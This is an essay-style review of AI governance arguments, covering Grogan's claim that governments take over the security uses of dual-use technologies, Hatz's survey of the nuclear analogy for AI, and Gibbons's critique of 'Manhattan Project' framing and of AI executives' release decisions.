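Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that who builds a technology makes no difference in the end. He says that every dual-use technology that has changed the power of states has come under government authority in its national security uses, "regardless of whether its origins were public or private". He cites nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography, and expects AI to follow them.

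The mechanism he describes is access to classified work. A government decides which people get security clearances and which companies may supply secret systems, so a firm cannot enter that market on its own terms. He points to the government's classified networks, which are separate from the public internet, as a model for a separate national security track in AI. He interprets the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic as a use of the same authority.

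Cryptography is a hard test because Grogan includes it in his list. He says the government classified encryption as a munition and made "mandatory key escrow demands" before the technology spread beyond its reach. But the munitions rules covered only exports, nobody had to buy the Clipper chip, the government's key escrow device, and the government later gave up most of its controls. It could still choose the codes for its own secrets, but it could no longer stop criminals and foreign governments from using strong codes, which had been its main security concern.

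Grogan's rule is true only if "security uses" means the government's own use. Read that way, it is not very informative, because a government can choose whether to allow any product into its classified systems, and the rule doesn't establish who protects a hospital from an AI-assisted attack.

His proposal for AI has the same limit. He argues that governments should prefer models whose weights they hold, because a supplier cannot later withdraw them. The Pentagon's trouble replacing Claude is a good practical argument for this. But if the weights are public, the government controls only its own copy.

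### Comparing AI with nuclear weapons

The nuclear comparison is popular because it seems to settle who should be in charge. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. They cover the early development of powerful technologies, military strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

Critics of the comparison object that a nuclear weapon has a narrow purpose, while AI has uses across the economy. They add that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private groups do much of the research, and that people disagree about how dangerous it is. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy, argues that the moment when a rival's AI becomes superintelligent would also be hard to identify. American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet atomic test in 1949 by collecting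 its radioactive traces, but no similar method could detect superintelligence. Its effects might also take years to spread, whereas everyone could see what had happened to Hiroshima. An agency may be slow to take charge of a danger that has no obvious starting point.

Hatz replies that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Policymakers can draw on it for concepts such as deterrence, see that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously, and learn from plans that failed. In 1946, for example, the American Baruch Plan proposed an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review attributes this to Soviet fears that the plan would preserve American dominance. An AI agreement that locked in one country's lead could meet the same objection.

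Other works in the review use nuclear history to argue about secrecy. One researcher concludes from Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project that an AI laboratory should not put off its safety work until just before it builds a very powerful system, because rivals would probably learn its main ideas and stay close behind. This argument assumes only that valuable secrets leak, so it can apply even if AI is unlike a bomb.

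Her defence is reasonable, but it makes the comparison hard to refute. If a nuclear policy worked, researchers can suggest copying it, and if it failed or does not fit AI, they can call that a lesson too. Hatz also selected works that use nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so her sample contains many people who found it helpful. The main problem may be that other comparisons get less attention. For instance, private drug companies have long had to prove to a public agency that their medicines are safe before selling them.

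Gibbons (*The Manhattan Project Mindset*, 2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She notes that in 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project for advanced AI, and that in 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". She wants the government to have time to deal with the threats from advanced AI. A race on the wartime model would also leave it unsettled who is responsible, as the original project did until 1946.

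Gibbons finds the comparison helpful in one respect. An American President alone can order the use of nuclear weapons, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly personal decision to release a model that might eventually harm millions of people. That harm would come later, through people who misuse the model, so it would be harder to trace to the person who approved the release. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the President's power to use nuclear weapons first. The President is at least elected, while the head of an AI company answers mainly to a board and investors.
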